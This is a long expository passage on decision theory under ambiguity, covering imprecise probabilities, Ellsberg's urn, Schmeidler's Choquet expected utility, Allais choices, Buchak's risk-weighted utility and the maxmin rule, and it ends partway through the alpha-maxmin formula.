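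Suppose that a rod is exactly 10 centimetres long and that measurements of it have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A person who starts by treating all lengths as equally likely will be more than 99 per cent confident, whatever her reading, that the rod is not within a tenth of a millimetre of 10 centimetres, and she will be wrong every time. A Bayesian can reply that she will seldom be wrong over many rods, because few are that close to a length chosen in advance. But this assumes that all lengths are equally common among the rods she measures, and someone who knows nothing about the rods cannot check that. Martin adds that such false confidence also affects less contrived hypotheses.

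### Sets of probabilities and betting prices

An agent with no single probability may still know what the evidence rules out. Decision theorists usually represent her beliefs by a set of priors, which contains every probability measure she takes seriously. For the urn with 30 red balls, every measure in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, and yellow gets the remainder in each measure. The lowest value for an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability.

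The whole set of measures contains more information than the lower and upper probabilities of each color. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. Every measure in the set also gives "black or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, which cannot be deduced from those bounds alone.

Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of John, who is 70, smokes and has a total cholesterol of 310. In May 2010, five online calculators put his risk of developing heart disease within ten years at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. Suppose that John has no reason to trust one calculator over another and takes every probability from 0.25 to 0.53 seriously. He can buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if he develops the disease. If he values small sums in proportion to their size, he can buy the ticket for up to $25, or sell it for $53 or more, without an expected loss under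 any of these probabilities. At prices in between, he neither buys nor sells.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as the highest price at which an agent will buy a bet and the lowest price at which she will sell it. For a Bayesian the two prices are the same. If she thinks a bet is worth $40, she will buy it for less and sell it for more, so she always finds at least one side acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who really suspends judgement should be able to turn down both sides.

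### Hidden beliefs and missing beliefs

John's range of 0.25 to 0.53 could mean two things. He may have an exact degree of belief, say 0.34, but be unable to tell what it is. Or he may have no exact degree of belief at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi called the first case "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate". Most writers now use "imprecise" for both.

Bayesians can easily accept that people don't know their own beliefs exactly, since nobody can feel the difference between a confidence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. But as the philosopher Katie Steele pointed out, a probability that the agent has without knowing it cannot explain Ellsberg's choices, because no single probability fits them. If the choices are a reasonable response to her evidence, that is because she has no exact degree of belief that the ball will be black.

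Miriam Schoenfield has defended a middle position, that the evidence always supports an exact degree of belief but people with limited powers of reasoning need not have it. This may be right for a juror weighing a thousand pages of testimony, but it is less convincing for the urn, where there is hardly anything to work out.

### A probability over probabilities

Bayesians can answer Keynes by assigning probabilities to probabilities. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, mentions an urn of 100 coins, half of which have a 3/4 chance of landing heads and half a 1/4 chance. For a coin drawn at random from this urn, the probability of heads is

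(1/2 × 3/4) + (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2,

the same as for a coin that is known to be fair. The difference appears after a toss. If the drawn coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises to 3/4, and the probability of heads on the next toss becomes

(3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 5/8.

For the fair coin, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Beliefs backed by a lot of evidence tend to change less when new evidence arrives, which Brian Skyrms called resiliency. A Bayesian therefore keeps track of the weight of evidence, but it is visible only in how she would revise her probabilities.

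Defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that this makes no difference to a single bet. Anyone who maximises expected utility averages over the coins and gets 1/2, so she is indifferent between betting on the drawn coin and betting on the fair one. Hill concludes that weight remains irrelevant for choice, however Bayesians represent it. He is right about a bet that she must accept or refuse at once, but not about every choice, because a Bayesian might pay to see the drawn coin tossed a few times before she bets and would pay nothing to watch the fair one. Most Bayesians would say that weight should be irrelevant when she must decide at once, since she has no chance to learn. Keynes's observation is a reason to give up single probabilities only if weight should matter even then, and people with Ellsberg's preferences disagree with Savage about whether it should.

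Sets of priors don't measure the weight of evidence very well either. Walley tentatively suggested using the gap between the upper and lower probabilities, but that gap may widen when an agent gains evidence, for example when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

Another difficulty is where the probabilities over probabilities come from. The philosopher James Joyce considers a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. If you spread your probability evenly over the biases, every number of heads from 0 to 100 in a hundred tosses is equally likely. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. So you must prefer betting $100 on fewer than 17 heads to betting it on rolling a one. Joyce doubts that you know enough about the coin to call the opposite choice a mistake.

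### Where does the set end?

Carr makes the same complaint about sets, using an example that Adam Elga devised for an argument about betting. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? If the evidence does not favour a probability of 0.44 over 0.78, it hardly favours the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over one from 0.2 to 0.80001.

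One could allow several ranges, but then a Bayesian could also allow several exact numbers. One could require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown, but the chances are nearly always unknown, so we would have to stop thinking some ordinary hypotheses more likely than others. Carr thinks the most natural way out is to blur the edges of the set by weighting each probability by how well it fits the evidence. But these weights look just like degrees of belief about which probability the evidence supports. If the agent uses them to take an average and then maximises expected utility, she is a Bayesian with a probability over probabilities.

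In some cases the evidence does determine the ends of the range. The range from 0 to 2/3 for black comes from counting the red balls. Exact probabilities for two events can also leave a range for the probability that both happen. Suppose an insurer gives a flood a probability of 0.6 and a power cut a probability of 0.7, but has no idea how they are connected. The probability of both cannot be above 0.6. It cannot be below 0.3, because 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3 and the excess over 1 must be overlap. To choose an exact figure, the insurer would have to assume something about the connection.

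The jellyfish is a harder case. Walley usually treated a set of probabilities as an incomplete description of what someone believes, so John might be sure he would buy the ticket at $25 and still be undecided about $26. This removes the false exactness, but Carr replies that it describes what we know about John's beliefs, when the question was which beliefs he ought to have.

A better answer may be to keep the weights without averaging them, since a weighted set becomes a single probability only if the agent chooses to average it. John could, for example, ignore poorly supported probabilities when little is at stake and consider them when a lot is. Carr does not claim to have ruled out every alternative of this kind.

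### Uncertainty about what to believe

Carr thinks that unclear evidence should make a person unsure what she ought to believe, and that she can be unsure in this way and still have exact probabilities. She can be 50 per cent confident that Joyce's coin will land heads and add that she has no idea how it is biased, because the 50 per cent describes her state of mind rather than the coin. She can also very slightly prefer the bet on fewer than 17 heads without thinking that the evidence requires everyone to share that preference.

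Unclear evidence also doesn't have to produce unclear beliefs. Suppose Carr promises you £100 if you give your lecture in neon yellow trousers, and the pair you wear is a borderline case. There may be no fact about whether she owes you the money, but she surely has no duty to pay you in some indeterminate way, "perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near you". Similarly, you may have no duty to hold an inexact belief even when there is no fact about which exact belief the evidence supports.

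This is a strong argument against Carr's target, the claim that unclear evidence requires imprecise beliefs. It is weaker against the claim that such beliefs are sometimes reasonable, although she thinks exact ones serve the same purpose better. Her view also gives the health official little help. Carr deliberately does not say what probability a person should assign in the toothpaste case, because she thinks the person should be unsure about that. The official still needs a number, has no reason for the one she picks and, on what Carr calls the most conservative view, should act on it whatever her doubts. A defender of imprecise probabilities can agree that Carr's agent recognises how poor her evidence is, but object that she then chooses as if it were good.

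### Unknown unknowns

The price of copper in twenty years may depend on a war or an invention that nobody has thought of yet. Bayesians who take human limits seriously think probabilities are still useful for dealing with such surprises, though a common view is that they aren't. A person can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and ask whether surprises are more likely to raise the price or to lower it. If she can't tell, she keeps her estimate but expects to revise it a great deal. In the meantime she looks for information and avoids commitments she can't reverse.

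This is good advice, and it accounts for much of the caution people associate with Knightian uncertainty. But the probability she reserves for the unimagined rests on even less evidence than her other probabilities. When she keeps her estimate because surprises could go either way, she is relying on the principle of insufficient reason again.

The same Bayesians argue that everyone has to act in the end, and that acting on a belief means turning it into a number. John can refuse to trade tickets, but he will still be either insured or uninsured. However, he can choose between the two without using a single probability. Suppose the disease would cost him $100 in bills, and he judges each option by the least favourable probability in his range. Without the ticket he faces an expected loss of $53, so he buys it for $40. If someone else is already paying his bills, the least favourable probability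 is 0.25, so the ticket is worth only $25 to him and he refuses it at the same price. He makes a definite choice in each case, but no single probability of heart disease explains both.

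## How can decision weights fail to be probabilities?

A decision weight is the number an agent multiplies an outcome's utility by when she values an act. John's weight for heart disease is 0.25 if the disease would bring him the better outcome and 0.53 if it would bring him the worse one. In the 1980s, the economist David Schmeidler built a theory for agents of this kind, who assign each event a single number, but whose numbers need not add up as probabilities do.

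Such a set of numbers is a capacity. A capacity v assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain event, and if the event E is part of the event F, then v(E) is no greater than v(F). A probability measure must also be additive, which means that if E and F cannot both happen, the number for "E or F" is the sum of the numbers for E and F. A capacity need not be additive. Machina and Siniscalchi use the following capacity for the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones.

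| Event | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 |
| Yellow | 1/6 |
| Red or black | 1/2 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |
| Any colour | 1 |

The weights for red and for "black or yellow" sum to 1, because the agent knows how many balls are red and how many are not. The separate weights for black and yellow sum to only 1/3, although "black or yellow" has a weight of 2/3. The agent assigns the other 1/3 to neither colour alone because she does not know how to divide it between them.

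### Why the obvious sum fails

One might value an act by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the capacity of the event that produces it, and adding the results. Suppose an act yields a utility of 0.7 if the ball is red, 0.8 if it is black and 0.9 if it is yellow. The sum is

(1/3 × 0.7) + (1/6 × 0.8) + (1/6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52.

A sure utility of 0.6 has a value of 0.6, because the certain event has a capacity of 1. The agent would choose it over an act that gives her more utility whichever ball comes out.

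Other capacities produce the opposite mistake. In Machina and Siniscalchi's example, each colour has a capacity of 1/2, so an act with utilities of 7, 8 and 9 scores 12 and ranks above a sure 10. Both errors arise because the total weight changes when one outcome splits into several slightly different ones.

### The Choquet integral

Schmeidler avoided the problem with a method of summation due to the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. The agent puts the outcomes in order from best to worst. The best outcome's weight is the capacity of the event that produces it. Each later outcome's weight is the gain in capacity when its event joins the events that produce better outcomes. If an act yields utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₙ on the events E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, its value is

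u₁v(E₁) + u₂[v(E₁ or E₂) − v(E₁)] + … + uₙ[1 − v(E₁ or … or Eₙ₋₁)].

The weights always sum to 1 because the gains add up to the capacity of the certain event, which is 1. The act with utilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 is now worth (1/6 × 0.9) + (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.7), or about 0.78, which is above 0.6. If the capacity is additive, each gain is the probability of the event, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

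Ellsberg's bets have only two outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 0, so each bet is worth the capacity of its winning colours.

| Bet | Value |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

The agent therefore has Ellsberg's preferences. Making yellow a winning colour adds 1/6 to the value of the bet on red but 1/2 to the value of the bet on black. If the agent had a single probability, this change would add the probability of yellow to both bets.

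Acts with three outcomes show how a colour's weight depends on the order in which payoffs rank the colours. If red pays $100, black $30 and yellow nothing, the act is worth 1/3 + (0.4 × 1/6) = 0.40. If yellow pays $100, black $30 and red nothing, it is worth 1/6 + (0.4 × 1/2), or about 0.37. Black pays $30 in both acts, but its weight is 1/6 when red pays more and 1/2 when yellow does.

### Schmeidler's theorem

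Which agents choose in this way? Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, answered this with a weaker form of the independence axiom, using acts that pay in lotteries. He called two acts comonotonic if they never order two states in opposite ways, so there is no pair of states s and t such that f pays more in s than in t while g pays more in t than in s. His axiom, comonotonic independence, requires the usual condition only when every two of the acts f, g and h are comonotonic:

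f is better than g only if αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h.

Schmeidler proved that an agent ranks acts by a Choquet integral if her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, she never objects to a better outcome in any state, she is not indifferent among all acts, and she obeys comonotonic independence. Her ranking determines the capacity uniquely, just as a ranking that meets Savage's conditions determines a unique probability.

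The axiom keeps independence for bets that cannot hedge each other. Bets on black and on yellow are not comonotonic, because each wins where the other loses. Choosing between them with a fair coin removes the unknown odds, so the mixture is worth 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, twice as much as either bet alone. Bets on black and on "black or yellow" are comonotonic. Mixing them with a fair coin gives utilities of 1 on black, 1/2 on yellow and 0 on red, so the mixture is worth 1/6 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, halfway between the values of the two bets, 1/6 and 2/3.

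The same arithmetic answers Raiffa's argument about the coin. His first gamble mixes bets worth 1/3 and 2/3, his second mixes bets worth 1/6 and 1/2, and both mixtures are worth 1/2. The first mixture is worth exactly the average of its bets, but the second is worth 1/6 more than the average of its bets because mixing them cancels out the unknown odds. An agent who accepts Schmeidler's axiom can therefore prefer each bet in the first gamble to its counterpart in the second and still be indifferent between the gambles.

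Cutting an act into layers shows why the axiom leads to the Choquet integral. The act that pays $100 on red, $30 on black and nothing on yellow has utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. It is the sum of 0.4 times the bet on "red or black" and 0.6 times the bet on red. These bets are comonotonic, so their values add, giving (0.4 × 1/2) + (0.6 × 1/3) = 0.40, as before. Every act can be divided into nested bets in this way. Schmeidler published the general result in 1986, and *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) restates it. A rule is a Choquet integral if and only if it never assigns a lower value to an act when its outcomes improve, is additive across comonotonic acts, and assigns the value 1 to a certain utility of 1.

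Schmeidler used lotteries with known odds to form his mixtures. In 1987 Gilboa obtained a similar theorem in Savage's setting, which does not use such lotteries.

### The Allais choices

People also break the sure-thing principle when they know all the odds. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
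|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and C and D also pay the same as each other on those tickets. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. No utilities can produce both preferences, because the preference for A requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the preference for D requires the reverse.

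John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, published in 1982, allows both. It transforms known probabilities with an increasing function w, where w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. An outcome's weight is w(chance of this outcome or a better one) minus w(chance of a better one). Adding up the outcomes' utilities with these weights gives a Choquet integral in which each event's capacity is w of its probability.

Let w(p) = p², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. Then:

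- A is worth 0.6.
- B is worth (0.10² × 1) + (0.99² − 0.10²) × 0.6, or about 0.592.
- C is worth 0.11² × 0.6, or about 0.007.
- D is worth 0.10² × 1 = 0.010.

In B, the 1 per cent chance of getting nothing has a weight of 1 − 0.99², about 2 per cent, which is enough to make the sure million better. Between C and D, the same 1 per cent raises the chance of winning from 10 to 11 per cent, which adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the weight of winning.

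Distorting known odds in this way cannot explain Ellsberg's choices. An agent who uses w still has a probability for each colour and still prefers whichever bet is more likely to win $100, so the three lines of algebra about red, black and yellow apply to her too. Schmeidler's agent, by contrast, can avoid unknown odds without making the Allais choices. A lottery with known odds is the same in every state, so any two such lotteries are comonotonic, and comonotonic independence then implies that she maximises expected utility when she chooses among them.

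In Gilboa's version the two attitudes are harder to separate, because the same capacity covers events with known and unknown odds. An agent's capacity for black must therefore be compared with her capacity for red. If both are 1/6, she may simply discount all chances of about one in three.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman combined these ideas in a psychological theory. In their original prospect theory of 1979, each outcome's weight depended only on its own probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replaced these weights with cumulative ones like Quiggin's and extended the theory to unknown odds. Their cumulative prospect theory has separate weighting functions for gains and losses, so it can describe a person who avoids unknown odds in one case and seeks them in the other. Both functions show diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability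 matters more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Going from no chance of a prize to a 5 per cent chance raises the prize's weight more than going from 40 to 45 per cent.

These theories have a mixed record as descriptions of behaviour. In *Comonotonic Independence*, Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994) tested whether people respect independence more when the options are comonotonic than they do in general. They do in the classic counterexamples to expected utility, but in the broader range of choices tested, comonotonic independence did no better than full independence, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The researchers concluded that rank-dependent theories need extra restrictions to describe behaviour better than expected utility does.

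### Buchak's defence of the Allais choices

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may weight outcomes by rank. In her encyclopedia entry, she compares two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences by giving the second cup less added utility than the first, which misdescribes the person who enjoys them equally.

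Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives the agent a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. With outcomes ordered from worst to best, an act is worth

u₁ + r(chance of u₂ or better) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Buchak starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least the agent can get, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p² and each cup has a utility of 1, a coin toss for two cups or none is worth 0 + 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, less than one cup for certain. The formula is the same as Quiggin's, but Buchak also claims that r expresses a legitimate attitude, namely how much the agent cares about benefits she gets only if things go well. The agent can follow the formula without being mistaken about the odds.

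A result by the economist Matthew Rabin supports the complaint about utility. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor she was, she must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, however large. Expected utility can explain caution about small sums only by assuming that extra money loses its value implausibly fast.

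Defenders of expected utility can reply that the Allais table omits regret. A person who gets nothing from B regrets giving up a sure million, whereas someone who gets nothing from D does not. If "$0 and regret" is a separate outcome, the choices no longer conflict with the theory. This reply is fair when people do fear regret. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever the theory fails, the theory rules out almost nothing. Savage's agent must also rank every possible act, so she would have to rank one that gives her regret over a sure million that nobody offered her.

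The coffee example shows that caution has two sources, only one of which is the declining value of extra goods, but it does not show that the other kind of caution is rational. Someone with a linear r, who maximises expected utility, may still ask why an outcome should count for less just because better things happen in fewer states. Buchak's critics also argue that her agents sometimes refuse free information and abandon their own plans when decisions are made in stages. Her argument does not extend to Ellsberg's choices, because her agent has a single probability for each event.

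### When the weights come from a set of probabilities

A capacity is convex if, for all events E and F,

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F).

If a capacity is convex, the weight of two mutually exclusive events together is at least the sum of their separate weights. Schmeidler proved that an agent who follows his theory has a convex capacity exactly when she considers hedging between two equally good acts, by mixing them, at least as good as choosing either one.

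The core of a capacity is the set of probability measures that give every event at least its capacity. If the capacity is convex, the Choquet integral of an act equals its lowest expected utility over the core, so the agent chooses as the maxmin rule would with the core as its set of priors. The urn's capacity is convex. In its core, red always has probability 1/3, and black has anything from 1/6 to 1/2. The least favourable measure for the bet on black gives black 1/6, and the least favourable for the bet on "red or yellow" gives those colours 1/2 together. Both values match the table of capacities.

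A capacity combines what the agent believes with how she feels about uncertainty, so her weights don't show that she thinks the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls. She may believe that any number from 0 to 60 is possible and merely dislike the uncertainty less than someone who always expects the worst. For the same urn and evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 1/9 for black and for yellow, and 4/9 for "red or yellow".

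Squaring probabilities also gives a convex capacity. With three equally likely states and w(p) = p², each state has a capacity of 1/9 and each pair has 4/9. A measure in the core must therefore give every state at least 1/9 and every pair at least 4/9, which leaves at most 5/9 for any one state. Machina and Siniscalchi state only the lower bound of 1/9, which would allow a measure of 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, even though its last two states together have 2/9 instead of the required 4/9. With both bounds, an act with utilities u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ has its lowest expected utility when the probabilities are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which are also its rank-dependent weights.

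Ambiguity aversion is hard to define by behaviour alone. Machina and Siniscalchi imagine a person betting on which of three cities in an unfamiliar country is warmest in May, using the squared weights. She might be certain that the cities are equally likely and distort the odds as an Allais chooser does, or she might think a range of probabilities is possible. Her bets on the cities would be the same in either case. Under Larry Epstein's definition, she is neutral towards ambiguity, because a single probability can explain how she ranks events. Under Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci's, she is averse, because they compare everyone with an expected-utility maximiser. To decide between the two explanations of her bets, one could offer her bets on three equally likely tickets. If she values those as she values the bets on the cities, distortion alone explains her choices.

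Epstein also showed that convexity is a poor test for Ellsberg's choices. Suppose an agent gives red 8/24, black and yellow 7/24 each, "black or yellow" 13/24, and the other two pairs 12/24 each. She makes both of Ellsberg's choices, but her capacity is not convex, because 13/24 is less than 7/24 + 7/24. Another agent gives red 1/12, black and yellow 1/6 each, "black or yellow" 1/3, and the other two pairs 1/2 each. Her capacity is convex, yet she prefers the bets with unknown odds. This second example is less of a problem for convexity than it seems, because the agent ignores that a third of the balls are red. If a convex capacity gives red 1/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3, and treats black and yellow alike, then black has at most 1/3 and "red or yellow" at most 2/3, so the agent can be indifferent but cannot prefer the unknown odds.

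Sets of priors can also contain information that no capacity preserves. Suppose an urn has equal numbers of black and yellow balls but an unknown number of red ones. An act with utilities of 1 on black, 1/2 on red and 0 on yellow has an expected utility of exactly 1/2 however many red balls there are. The lowest possible probability is 0 for black and 1/2 for "red or black". A Choquet agent who uses these lower probabilities as her capacity values the act at only 0 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4, because the capacity does not preserve the fact that black and yellow are equally common.

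### Machina's urn with 101 balls

Ellsberg's bets have two outcomes, and the Choquet rule has difficulty with bets that have more. Machina (2009) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* that the rule may face the same kind of difficulty that Ellsberg's examples created for Savage's theory. In one version of Machina's example, an urn holds 50 balls that are each red or black and 51 that are each green or yellow.

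| Act | Red | Black | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $45 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | $45 | $40 | $45 | $40 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $45 | $40 | $0 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $40 | $45 | $0 |

Act 1 pays the higher amount on exactly 50 balls. Act 2 pays it on an unknown number, though the extra ball among the green and yellow balls slightly favours act 2. An ambiguity-averse person may well prefer act 1. Acts 3 and 4 both depend on unknown numbers of balls, so they differ less in ambiguity. The extra ball may then lead her to prefer act 4.

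The Choquet rule does not allow this combination. In both pairs, the value of the odd-numbered act minus the value of the even-numbered one is

[u($45) − u($40)] × [v(red or black) − v(red or green)].

Raising the payment on red to $1,000 and lowering the payment on yellow to $0 makes no difference, because red was already among the best colours and yellow among the worst. The rule keeps only part of the sure-thing principle. Changing a payment that the bets have in common does not affect the choice between them if the order of the states stays the same.

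Most other theories of ambiguity have the same problem. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) lists the maxmin rule and several of its generalisations among the models in which a preference for act 1 over act 2 implies a preference for act 3 over act 4. But the example depends on how much one ball matters compared with a possible $1,000, and a defender of the Choquet rule could say she has no clear preference between acts 3 and 4.

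Machina and Siniscalchi describe a case that is harder to dismiss. A coin is very slightly bent, and an urn holds one ball, either black or white. In the first bet, if the ball is black, the agent wins $8,000 on heads and loses $8,000 on tails; if it is white, no money changes hands. In the second, if the coin lands tails, she wins $8,000 on white and loses $8,000 on black; if it lands heads, no money changes hands. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would presumably prefer the first bet, because the coin rather than the urn settles the $16,000 difference between winning and losing. But both bets lose on tails and black, while the first wins on heads and black and the second on tails and white. If the agent gives those two winning events the same capacity, the Choquet rule makes her indifferent between the bets.

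One response is to treat a bet on the urn as a two-step gamble, with the urn's contents determined in the first step. In Uzi Segal's 1987 model, the agent finds the sure amount she considers as good as the bet for each possible mix of balls, then values the lottery over those amounts. She distorts the probabilities at both steps. Suppose she thinks that Ellsberg's 60 uncounted balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and that her weighting function is w(p) = (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1). A bet on red is then worth 0.230 and a bet on black 0.208, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.552 and "red or yellow" 0.521, so she makes the choices Ellsberg described.

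Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, showed that this model can also accommodate Machina's examples. The model assumes, however, that the agent values a two-step gamble differently from a one-step gamble with the same overall odds, even when she knows the odds at each step. Halevy's ambiguity-averse subjects tended to do this, but it is harder to defend as a response to missing evidence, because no evidence is missing when the odds are known.

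## What does the maxmin rule do?

The maxmin rule works directly with a set of priors, so the agent needs no capacity. She calculates the expected utility of an act under every prior in her set, takes the lowest figure as the act's value, and chooses the act with the highest value. If C is the set of priors and u is her utility function, the value of an act f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

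where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f when P gives the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offered the rule as an explanation of Ellsberg's choices and worked out which agents follow it. They published the result in 1989. On their account, a person who knows too little to settle on one prior considers several, and because she dislikes uncertainty, she judges each bet by the prior that is worst for it.

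For the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, the widest sensible set contains every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3. A narrower set contains only those priors that also give black a probability between 2/9 and 4/9, which corresponds to between 20 and 40 black balls.

| Bet | Value with black from 0 to 2/3 | Value with black from 2/9 to 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
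| Black | 0 | 2/9 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent with the wide set values the bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if all 60 uncounted balls were black. No single urn fits both assumptions, and using both lets her make Ellsberg's choices, which no agent with one probability can make. She also values "red or yellow" the same as red alone, even though it wins on every yellow ball too.

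The narrower set removes that oddity and still produces Ellsberg's choices. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that any set produces these choices if red is fixed at 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it. Even the narrower set is rather pessimistic, because it gives the worse of the two unknown colours two-thirds of the probability they share, while nearly all the subjects in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment gave it less than 65 per cent.

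### Hedging and the axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler used acts whose outcomes are lotteries and kept all the conditions of Schmeidler's theorem except comonotonic independence, which they replaced with two other conditions.

Certainty independence applies only to mixtures with a constant act x, which yields the same lottery in every state:

f is better than g if and only if αf + (1 − α)x is better than αg + (1 − α)x.

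An agent with the wide set prefers red, worth 1/3, to black, worth 0. Suppose a fair coin gives her either her bet or a sure $30, which has a utility of 0.4. The mixture with red is worth about 0.37 and the mixture with black 0.20, so she still prefers red. If the coin gives her a bet on yellow instead of the $30, her preference reverses. The mixture of red and yellow is worth 1/6, because there may be no yellow balls, while the mixture of black and yellow is worth 1/3, because its odds are known.

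Full independence rules out this reversal, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom ignores hedging. A constant, such as a sure $30, cannot hedge anything. They also argue that a person can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act, so she is less likely to reverse her preference.

The other condition, uncertainty aversion, means that the agent likes hedging or is indifferent to it. If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, the bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 with the wide set and 2/9 with the narrower one, but their half-half mixture is worth 1/3 with either set.

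The maxmin agent can answer Raiffa's objection as Schmeidler's agent does, by valuing both of his coin tosses at 1/2. The objection is harder to answer if she has her own coin, because she can toss it to choose between black and yellow and get the same odds as red. She then seems to have no reason to prefer red. The usual answer is that the coin gives her those odds only until it lands. After that, she holds a bet on one colour with unknown odds, and if she applies the rule afresh, she would give up something to exchange it for a bet on red. This defence relies on admitting that she may not keep to her own plans.

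### How the axioms produce a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when some utility function and some set of priors represent it by the maxmin rule. The choices determine the utility function except for its zero and unit. They also determine the set uniquely if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its limits and every average of its members. Adding an average of two priors already in the set doesn't change the minimum expected utility, so the agent's choices are the same with or without it.

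The proof begins with constant acts. For these, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities. Every other act is as good as some constant act, and the constant act's utility is the value of both. The agent's ranking now assigns a value to any list of utilities, with one utility for each state. Certainty independence implies that raising every utility on a list by the same amount raises the list's value by that amount, and that doubling every utility doubles the value. Together with uncertainty aversion, it implies that the value of the sum of two lists is at least the sum of their values.

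These properties are enough to produce the priors. Take any list of utilities and consider all the lists that are at least as good. Because the agent likes hedges, an average of two lists in this region is also in the region. The region is therefore convex, and a flat surface can touch it at the original list without cutting through it. The slope of the surface gives each state a weight. The weights can't be negative, since the agent never objects to an improvement, and they can be scaled to add up to 1, so they form a probability measure. Under this measure, the original list's expected utility equals its value, and every other list's expected utility is at least as high as its own value. Doing this for every list yields the set of priors, and the value of each act is its lowest expected utility over that set.

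For Savage's agent, the surface has the same slope wherever it touches. An agent with the narrower set assigns probability 4/9 to black and 2/9 to yellow when yellow pays more, and swaps the two probabilities when black pays more.

Like a capacity, the set need not describe what she believes about the urn. Nehring (2016) cautions that a result of this kind is a compact redescription of behaviour. It may suggest a psychological explanation, but choices alone do not formally imply the thoughts behind them.

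### Three descriptions of the same choices

Ellsberg had proposed a rule of his own. In Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he supposed that a person can weigh all her evidence and arrive at a best estimate of the probabilities, but that other distributions may still seem reasonable to her. He then valued each act at

ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions),

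where ρ, between 0 and 1, is her confidence in the estimate. In his *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, he wrote that such people act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst".

Suppose her best estimate is 30 black balls, she finds every mix reasonable, and ρ is 2/3. The bet on black is worth (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/9, and "red or yellow" is worth (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. The maxmin rule gives the same values with the narrower set. The two rules agree on every act for this urn because averaging the best estimate with each possible mix, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, produces the narrower set.

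The α-maxmin rule also takes account of the best case. An act is worth

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

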